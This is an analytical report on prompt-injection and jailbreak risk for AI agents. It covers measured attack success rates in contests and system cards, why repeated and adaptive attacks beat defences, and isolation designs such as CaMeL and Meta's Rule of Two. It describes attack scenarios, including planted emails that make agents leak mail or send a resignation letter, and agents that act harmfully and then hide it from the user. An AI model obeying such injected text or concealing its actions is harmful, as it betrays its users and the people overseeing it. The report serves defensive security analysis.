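Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their mistakes were independent, but in practice the mistakes overlap. An attacker who hides text from one filter may hide it from every filter that processes the same version of the text. Layers therefore add most when they use different evidence. Account enforcement, for example, can detect a hundred requests that look suspicious together but each looked acceptable alone.

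Layers also make attacks take more effort and yield less useful results. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of attempts against their system, no attack got answers to all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is strong evidence against a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a whole category of forbidden content, but an attack could still have succeeded on some of the questions. Anthropic argues that a wide safety margin helps with these partial successes, because many of them reach only material that was probably harmless.

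A security boundary must enforce a rule regardless of the input, as a read-only database account does. A moderation filter only estimates whether text is dangerous, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until the estimate is wrong. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It notes that all software has vulnerabilities, but accepts that ordinary software flaws are generally easier to find and fix.

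A filter or trained refusal that has withstood many attacks can still fail. Willison discusses an email assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts and agrees that training has made prompt injection much harder, but he still advises against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. If the 6,000 attempts were independent and typical of future attacks, the success rate would probably be below 0.05%, by the statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of failed attempts. But that estimate does not apply to an attacker with a better method, who may need to succeed only once.

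Products should therefore rely on filters more against users who request forbidden content than against outsiders who try to steal data. When a user asks for a forbidden image or instructions for a weapon, the output itself is the harm. A permission system cannot judge what an image shows, so a product that offers image editing has to rely on imperfect filters and refusals. Stealing data through an assistant also requires access to the data and a way to send it out, and ordinary software can remove either. If Atlassian's setting had removed the tool that opens web addresses, Rovo could not have used that tool to send documents to an outsider, however persuasive the hidden text was.

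## How often do attacks succeed, in tests and in practice?

Anyone relying on trained refusals and filters to stop attacks needs to know how often they fail. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed. This rate depends on which system they test, who attacks it, how many tries the attacker gets and who decides whether an attack worked.

The success rate of attacks depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. The 464 participants hid instructions in emails, files and web pages that an agent would process. They could try an attack as often as they liked and submit it for judging only when the result looked promising. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and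 succeeded 8,648 times, so the success rate was 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. The researchers use the rate per attempt, which ranged across the 13 models from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Who attacks and who judges

Unlike most real attackers, the participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. But the rates average over all participants, including beginners, so an expert with the same information could do better.

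In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker had to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Ordinary code checked the action, and a language model scored the answer the user would see.

This requirement lowered the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer met the conditions in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5% success rate. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its answer met the conditions in about 24% of cases. Counting every harmful action as a success would roughly double Gemini's rate and quadruple Opus's.

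Code can check whether an agent sent an email, but not whether an answer to a forbidden question would help someone, so researchers mostly use automated judges to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of these judges with human labels. In one set of 330 answers that were not refusals, about 35% of the answers that the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark counted as successes were ones humans had labeled failures. The best judge, JADES, wrongly counted 3.9% of the failures in that set as successes, and 5.8% of those in another.

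Such errors matter most when attacks rarely work. If 1% of attacks succeed and the judge also counts 5.8% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate will be nearly 7%, mostly because of misjudged failures.

### The model alone or the whole product

A developer can test a model alone or with the safeguards that surround it in a product. For its Claude browser extension, Anthropic tested the model alone, with the original safeguards, and with improved ones. Such a comparison shows how much of the protection a company would lose if it used the same model in its own software without those safeguards.

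Safeguards can substantially reduce the success rate of attacks and still leave it high. VentureBeat reports on Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. The type of task affected the success rate more than the safeguards did in these tests, so a rate measured on one type of task can mislead a company that uses the model for another.

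### Attackers who adapt

Many tests reuse a fixed set of attacks. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, gives an agent tasks to complete with tools, with hostile instructions planted in the data the tools return. This was closer to how companies use agents than earlier benchmarks, which had mostly tried single prompts on chat models. But AgentDojo's attacks were public, so developers could design defences that stopped those attacks and little else.

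According to the security company Penligent, the US standards agency NIST used the AgentDojo benchmark to test an agent based on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that NIST developed for this agent succeeded 81% of the time.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored their attacks to each defence, using several kinds of automated search and an online contest with more than 500 people. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

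Three of the 12 defences work by changing the prompt, and two of these, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to stop prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the untrusted material so the model can distinguish it from its instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human participants also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The third defence, RPO, adds a prompt optimised to block jailbreaks, and two kinds of automated attack got past it 96% and 98% of the time.

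Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they were testing whether the defences could hold at all, not how much effort it would take to break them. Their 95% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. But it shows that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence is safe against a determined attacker.

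Contests also measure adaptive attacks, because contestants change their approach when an attack fails. In a contest in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. Gray Swan ran the contest, and the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. The 44 scenarios included direct attacks by a user and instructions hidden in outside data. Automated judges assessed the attacks, and government experts ruled on appeals that needed closer review.

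*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attack attempts, of which 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The paper gives a higher average rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, which can each contain several attempts. By that measure, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time when the attacker was the user and 27.1% when the instructions arrived in outside data. Participants successfully attacked every model in every type of scenario they tried on it.

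The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one query per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten queries most models came close to 100%. These rates are high partly because every attack in the collection had already worked on some model. Selection also raised the rate in the later contest, where attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of all attempts but in 45% of runs with selected attacks. The 45% figure is a better guide to the success rate of an attacker who already has a good collection of attacks, while 8.5% is a better guide for one starting from nothing.

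### The newest figures from developers

AI companies publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. Anthropic uses a benchmark drawn from Gray Swan's contests, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives an attack success rate of 0.1% after one try, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. The rate after fifteen tries was highest, at 4.1%, when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. It was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for ordinary tool use.

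Gray Swan ran these tests without the protections against prompt injection that Anthropic adds to many of its products, so a full product may do better. The results also don't measure the model alone, because the tests included Anthropic's general safety classifiers. In 23% of runs, a classifier passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as it would for a customer.

The 0.1% comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. With so few successes, the true rate for these attacks could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%, allowing for chance alone.

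The choice of attacks matters more than this statistical error. When Opus 5 came out, the news site The Decoder reported that the attack success rate after fifteen tries was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. The September card lists them at 4.8% and 6.5%. By then, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, which probably explains most of the increase.

In the September card, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from another company, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after fifteen tries. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic, a competitor, published these numbers, though Gray Swan ran the tests. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested rival models through their public access points, which may or may not include extra safeguards. The card leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to those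 models would make them look worse than the rest.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. When the instructions arrived in material such as emails, web pages or files, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The indirect rates for Sol's sister models, Terra and Luna, were slightly lower. These figures don't show whether Sol is more resistant than Fable 5.1, because the attacks, tasks and number of tries all differ. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, but a jailbreak test does not measure how well an agent resists malicious instructions in an email.

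A result of zero also has a margin of error. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. The true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of scenarios when no attack succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

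### What repeated tries add

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, this chance is just over 50% after 69 tries, 63% after 100, and 87% after 200.

Real tries are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It gives too high a result whenever some targets are consistently harder than others. Suppose the average success rate is 1% per try, but half the targets can never be broken and the other half are broken 2% of the time. After 100 tries on each target, the attacker will have broken 87% of the weak targets and none of the rest, which is 43% overall, while the formula gives 63%.

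Published tests show this pattern. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's September card.

| Model | Rate after one try | Number of tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
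| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The gap is small after ten or fifteen tries and large after a hundred. By then, the attacker has broken most of the easy scenarios and is mainly retrying the hard ones.

The formula's result is too low when attackers learn what works, because they can then reuse attacks that succeed more often than average. Dziemian and colleagues found that one template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The success counts for some models rose sharply after participants found such templates. When the researchers reran attacks that had once succeeded against a Claude or GPT model, the attacks worked again at least half the time, although only 0.5% to 1.3% of all attempts on the Claude models had succeeded.

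An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. Anthropic points out that the same hostile email can go to a thousand inboxes. With a success rate of 0.1% per inbox, the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one assistant follows the email's instructions. But if all thousand assistants use the same model and settings, the email will tend to work on many of them or on none. The attack is then more likely to fail everywhere, but a successful email could compromise far more assistants than the average of one in a thousand.

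### From a successful test to a theft

In these tests, the hostile text is already in material that the agent will read. A real thief has to get it there and, if the model follows it, get the data out. The chance of a theft is therefore the chance that the text reaches the model, times the chance that the model follows it, times the chance that the data gets out. If those chances were 10%, 4% and 25% (invented figures), one hostile email in a thousand would succeed, even though a test of the model would show a 4% success rate. These extra steps explain part of the gap between test results and known thefts.

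Reported cases of hostile text, such as the phishing campaign that Barracuda analysed and Alibaba Cloud's messages to AI agents, show that people have begun to write instructions for these systems, but not how often the systems followed them.

Counts of hostile instructions on the open web also cannot be turned into a success rate. A security company can search pages for hidden text addressed to AI models, but it cannot see how many agents read each page, what data they had access to or what they did next. Some of the text may also be a researcher's demonstration or a joke. The counts can show whether attempts are becoming more common if the company searches the same way each time.

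According to public accounts, attackers used methods other than hidden instructions to a model in the thefts confirmed in 2026, from three inference providers and from Together AI, and in the earlier misuse of Azure customers' keys. The Copilot attacks and GhostApproval did depend on manipulating an assistant, but they have no known victims.

One reason is that security researchers usually find such a flaw, report it privately and publish only after the vendor has fixed it. On a hosted service the fix reaches every customer at once, so a criminal who learns of the attack from the publication is too late to use it. Atlassian's Rovo was an exception, because PromptArmor published while the agent was still vulnerable.

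A statement that nobody has exploited a flaw is also more reliable coming from a vendor that searched its own records than from the researcher who found the flaw.

### Low interest or poor detection?

Criminals may have had little reason to attack assistants so far because other attacks are easier. Someone who can copy requests at an inference provider gets data from many customers at once, and someone who finds a key on a public website can use it without manipulating a model. EchoLeak, by contrast, had to bypass several safeguards.

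Alternatively, thefts may happen without anyone noticing. The Gray Swan contest showed that an agent can take a harmful action and then give its user a normal-looking answer. Most agents log their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to check effectively. Companies can miss a theft too, as the three breached providers in the Dragos experiment did.

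The formula for repeated tries helps to estimate how many thefts poor detection could hide. If each theft had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be a 37% chance that 100 thefts all stayed secret, but only about a 0.004% chance that 1,000 did. If the chance of becoming public were 10%, 50 thefts would almost certainly produce at least one public case. The 1% and 10% figures are invented, and thefts by one careful group would tend to stay hidden or come to light together, so the real number of hidden thefts could be larger than these calculations suggest.

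Poor detection could easily hide espionage against a few chosen companies. It explains the lack of known mass crime less well, because victims notice when money disappears or they cannot log in to an account. They might still blame ordinary phishing, particularly if the hostile email also contained a lure for the human reader, as in Barracuda's example.

Criminals' low interest therefore probably explains more of the gap, at least for large-scale crime. But their interest will stay low only as long as they have easier ways to get the same data. Companies could test this explanation by adapting Dragos' method and placing fake passwords in mailboxes that assistants read. If somebody used one, investigators would know which mailbox to examine, though they would still have to rule out an ordinary break-in.

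## Which designs limit the damage, and at what cost?

Developers can train a model to ignore hostile instructions, or they can design the system around it to limit the harm it can do if it follows them. Training makes successful attacks rarer but does not reduce the harm each one does. Limits on the model's data, tools and outgoing messages reduce that harm, but they usually prevent some useful work too.

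In an NCSC post, David C puts most weight on limiting the harm from prompt injection. Parameterised queries and better defaults eventually made SQL injection rare, but only after attacks had peaked around 2010 and companies had suffered years of data leaks. David C warns of a similar wave as companies add language models to most applications, and doubts that a similar fix will end it. He therefore advises developers to treat prompt injection as a permanent risk and rely on safeguards written in ordinary code. He also cautions them against products that claim to "stop" the attacks, and suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

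OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published the same month, takes a similar view, comparing prompt injection to online scams and calling it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent. To find the agent's weaknesses, OpenAI trained another model to attack it. The attacking model tested each hostile text in a simulator and revised it based on how the agent reasoned and acted. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist such attacks.

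OpenAI also says that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult. Guarantees are easier to give for the software around the model, because it can withhold a tool altogether.

### Fewer rights, for a shorter time

Under the rule of least privilege, a component gets only the rights its task requires. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes how to apply this rule to agents. When a user assigns a task, the system issues a token that records who asked, which agent is acting and what the task covers. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action. The service that holds the data checks the agent's authority again. The credentials stay out of the model's context, so hostile text cannot make the model reveal them.

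If a clerk's AI assistant has a credential that only gives access to this morning's unread mail, malicious instructions in an invoice cannot make it search years of correspondence, because the mail server enforces the limit even if the model follows the instructions. But the unread messages may be confidential, and they can still leak if the assistant has a way to send them out. A short-lived credential also remains usable until it expires, and OpenAI points out that stopping an agent does not necessarily cancel credentials it has already received.

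An agent's permissions are often broader than its task. In an example from the guide, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The agent may be allowed to pay that supplier that amount, but nobody authorised it to enter into a new contract. OpenAI recommends a separate approval for such commitments.

David C reports a stricter rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of anyone whose information it processes. A stranger who emails the clerk an invoice cannot search the clerk's mailbox, so an assistant that has read the invoice could not search the mailbox either. It could summarise the invoice but not check the bank details against earlier invoices from the same supplier.

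### Limits on where data can go

A company can configure its network to allow connections only to approved addresses, and its mail server to send only to approved recipients. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers, suggests a finer limit, under which agents that use the web may open addresses that a trusted source returned but not addresses they composed themselves, since those could contain private data.

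These limits fail if an approved service forwards the data, as Teams and Bing did in the attacks on Copilot. They also fail if the restricted program can get around them, as Copilot's code interpreter did.

Letting an assistant email only colleagues prevents direct data theft but leaves other attacks possible. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker could make the assistant ask a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. The request would come from an account the colleague trusts. The restriction also prevents the assistant from answering a new customer until somebody approves the address.

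### Asking the user first

An assistant can also show the clerk each email before sending it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a small burden in a desktop mail program, where the clerk asked for the message and expects to check it. Checking is much harder through a voice interface. A careful clerk would notice a wrong recipient or an altered paragraph, but could miss data hidden in invisible characters.

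People also stop reading requests when they see too many, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose the clerk receives 30 requests a day over 250 working days, and only one is hostile. The clerk has to spot that one among 7,500, after months in which approving everything was correct.

Approval requests work better when they are less frequent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes three levels of control. The assistant would read ordinary data without asking, request a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files, and need stronger approval for anything external or irreversible. Each request must also describe the action accurately, which the requests in GhostApproval did not. OpenAI's guide advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the data or system affected and the destination, because the name of a familiar service is not enough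 information.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Marking untrusted text adds little overhead, and David C accepts that it makes attacks harder. But it works only if the model treats the marked text as untrusted, and adaptive attacks usually got past Spotlighting, a defence that relies on marking. Isolation is stronger because it controls which model reads the text and what that model can do afterwards.

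Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe while they depend on current language models. They instead describe six design patterns for agents with narrower abilities. All six are designed to prevent untrusted text from triggering harmful actions.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Little through outside data, because the model does not read it |
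| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text without tools | Falsify what the reading model returns |
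| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words once they have served their purpose | Influence the steps before the deletion |

If a user asks a plan-then-execute agent to send today's schedule to the boss, the agent commits in advance to reading the calendar and emailing the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can then change the text of the email, but it cannot add a recipient or make the agent search the mailbox.

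Map-reduce suits tasks that treat each document separately, such as finding this month's invoices and sending them to the accounts department. A separate isolated model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a file that tricks the model into labelling it an invoice, but could also get a file sent to the accounts department by submitting a real invoice.

Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own request. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to obtain a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's words before the model writes the answer.

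### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, is the best-known code-then-execute system. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. CaMeL's developers found a flaw in that pattern, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. For example, a user might ask an assistant to send Bob a document when Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planning model never reads the notes, so hostile text in them cannot add a new action. But the text can make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the planned email then goes to the attacker.

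CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. If the user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder, it works as follows:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of the language Python, that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
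3. The interpreter gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools and must return an email address.
4. The interpreter labels that address as coming from the email. Anything the program derives from it inherits the label.
5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter applies a rule for the sending tool. If the user's policies list the address as trusted, it sends the message. Otherwise it can ask the user.

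These labels, called capabilities in CaMeL, record a value's sources and who may read it, so a rule can also stop a confidential file from being sent to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

CaMeL's separate planner protects the control flow, which is the choice and order of actions, while its labels and rules protect the data flow, meaning the values that go into those actions. The control flow stays protected even if an attack on the reading model succeeds, because nothing that model returns can add a step to the program. The data flow is only as well protected as the rules make it, and somebody has to write those rules for each tool.

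### Security and lost usefulness in tests

Researchers have mostly tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in its developers' evaluation. Later tests by other researchers found that it resisted all of the benchmark's attacks, but at a higher cost.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a run of an adapted CaMeL on 97 tasks.

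| Test | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, data-flow rules off | 32 and 34 of 48, depending on the model | 5 of 622 completed runs |
| Garby and colleagues, data-flow rules on | 18 of 48 with either model | 0 of 588 completed runs |
| *SecureClaw*'s adapted version | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |

SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 tasks but let a few attacks succeed. The tests used different tasks and settings, so their completion rates are not directly comparable. The results of Garby and colleagues have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points because they cover only 16 different tasks.

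In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, such as a payment when the user asked for a summary of recent transactions. The separate planner generally defeats these attacks even with the rules off. The rules are needed for the rest, but turning them on nearly halved the number of completed tasks.

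*CapLite* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a related design for small models. Without the component that checks the values going into each action, the agents completed 5.6 percentage points more tasks, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. A company could reasonably use the separate planner everywhere and apply strict rules only to actions such as payments and outside email.

CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026). Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, estimated in 2025 that an assistant reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds, because each email needs its own call to the reading model. They also warn that large organisations may have hundreds of tools, each with rules to write and maintain.

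Checking the rules only when the program reaches a tool also causes delay. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security agent that investigates an alert at length and then fails at the last step because it lacks approval to disconnect a computer. The paper's extension checks the whole program before it runs and has the planner repair it if it would break a rule, but the check can reject some safe programs.

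CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to maintain policies and may tire of approval requests. Willison adds that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jetlagged. Willison still considers CaMeL the first credible defence against prompt injection that does not simply add more AI.

### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it does not protect a user who pastes in hostile text. Tallam and Miller also point out that it does not inspect the answer the user reads. If an email contains a false instruction, a summary of the email may repeat it, and the user may carry it out.

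Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. If an attacker has replaced the file's contents, the agent does exactly what the user asked and still pays the wrong person. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. A system that tracks data can block all payments based on files, but it cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a fraudulent one.

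Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL labels a value as secret if the program changes it because of secret data. If the secret causes the program to leave a value unchanged, the interpreter adds no label, even though the unchanged value reveals something about the secret. The tracking also didn't cover the loop that retries failed programs, so repeated attempts could reveal a secret one bit at a time.

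A computer-checked proof shows that their own system's tracking has no gaps of this kind. With GPT-5.2, the system completed 36 of the 48 banking tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on the task of making a payment according to instructions in a file. The system is more useful than CaMeL partly because its planner may decide, before reading any outside data, to trust certain values. Without this exception, one model completed 30 tasks instead of 36 and another 26 instead of 31, but the attack through the payment file failed.

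Connecting several protected agents can remove the protection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with CaMeL's separate planner but no data-flow rules. A coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent, had them summarised, and asked a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. Hidden text from the database remained in the summary. The coordinating agent had treated this text as untrusted data, but the messaging agent received it as part of a request, and its planner treated every request as trusted. The messaging agent sent the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

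On one benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues then gave the agents a separate channel for untrusted data, which reduced the rate to 0.0%. This version completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to isolate, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program in advance, with branches for everything that might appear on the screen. These programs contained 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the separation.

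An attacker could still influence which branch the program took. For example, the program could click an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice, because the plan already included a step for closing such notices. Rules on data flow do little to prevent this, since a click at a certain point on the screen can do anything from closing a window to deleting a file.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule is much simpler than CaMeL. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it limits an agent to two of these three abilities in one session: [A] processing untrustworthy inputs, [B] accessing sensitive systems or private data, and [C] changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft and widens the last to include changes such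 as deleting a file.

Meta describes three ways for an email assistant to comply. The assistant can read mail only from trustworthy senders, which removes [A]. It can work without sensitive data, for instance in a test environment, which removes [B]. Or it can send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which limits [C]. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal files.

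Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that following the rule limits what an agent can do, and that asking for approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Agents do lose function, but this follows from the problem the rule addresses, and it happens with CaMeL too. The objection to approval is stronger, because an agent with all three properties and a tired reviewer complies with the rule but may be no safer than one with no reviewer.

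The rule can also give a false impression of safety. Meta's diagram, as described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every combination of two properties "Safe". But Meta says in its text that compliant designs can still fail, and that the rule does not cover lesser results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. In the clerk's case, a summary containing the attacker's bank details could be the most expensive result.

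Developers also have to account for every source of untrusted text. A trusted colleague may forward a hostile message, and an assistant with memory may carry hostile text from one session into the next, as CoSnitch showed.

### The clerk's mailbox under each design

Suppose the hidden text in the invoice tells the clerk's assistant to find password-reset messages and send them to the attacker. Most of the designs would stop or reduce this leak, but each would also prevent the assistant from doing something the clerk might want.

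| Design | Effect on the leak | Useful work it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Access to today's unread mail only | Limits the loss to today's messages | Questions about older correspondence |
| No sending, and no outside links or images in answers | Stops it if no other route exists | Sending replies and opening links from an answer |
| Sending only to approved addresses | Stops emails to the attacker | Replying to new customers |
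| Approval of every outgoing message | Stops it if the clerk notices | Answering mail while the clerk is away |
| Reading mail from known senders only | Stops it unless a known sender passes on the text | Sorting enquiries from new customers |
| A separate model for each message, with restricted answers | Stops it, because the model that reads the invoice sees no other mail | Summaries that draw on several messages |
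| CaMeL with strict data-flow rules | Stops it, because the plan or the rules do not allow the email | Acting on requests that arrive by email |

The drawbacks of isolation depend on what the clerk asks for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give three typical requests to an email assistant, and isolation suits some of them far better than others.

The easiest case is a question about a project's status. The plan is to search the mailbox, summarise the results and show them to the clerk, so no step sends anything. But if the reading model receives ten messages together, a hostile one can make it copy private details from the other nine into the answer. If the interface then loads an image from an outside address, the data can leak as it did in EchoLeak. CaMeL's planner does not prevent this, so either the interface must also block outside images or the reading model must process each message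 separately.

The clerk may also ask the assistant to tell regular contacts about an upcoming holiday. The plan cannot list the recipients in advance, but ordinary code can find them by counting who writes most often, without a model reading the messages. An attacker who sent enough email might get onto the list, but would receive only the holiday notice.

The hardest request to handle is a reply to an email with the information its sender wants. The sender's text determines what the assistant looks for, and the answer goes back to the sender. If the sender is an attacker, this is the leak the designs are meant to prevent. Strict rules would block the reply or require approval, and the clerk would have to judge whether the sender should receive each piece of information.

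The clerk's employer could therefore let the assistant read and summarise mail freely, as long as its answers cannot load external content. It could require approval for each outgoing message, with the recipient and full text shown on screen. The assistant could then no longer send replies unattended, but it would keep most of its value.

### What vendors have adopted

Products have mainly adopted the simpler controls. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the Atlas agent could work in a "logged out mode", without the user's account credentials. This mode is a form of least privilege, and it rules out any task that needs the user's accounts. Watch Mode was meant to keep users aware of what the agent did on sensitive sites. Atlas also asks for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email.

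Microsoft reportedly offers another simple control, an option to exclude outside communications from some Copilot answers. The ReLeak attack on the supposedly isolated code interpreter showed that customers need tests of such controls as well as descriptions.

OpenAI's August 2026 guide recommends that companies use short-lived credentials, outbound limits and independent approval, but it is not evidence that they have adopted these measures. The 2026 studies of CaMeL and related designs used benchmarks and simulated tools, so they do not show how employees would cope with blocked tasks and approval requests. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards "less governed alternatives". For example, a clerk whose assistant refuses to read a new customer's email might paste it into a personal chatbot that the employer does not control.

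## What does the public record leave out?

A company choosing an assistant needs to know which limits each product has and how similar products have failed. Much of this information is not public, and the rest is scattered across product documentation, vulnerability records and incident databases.

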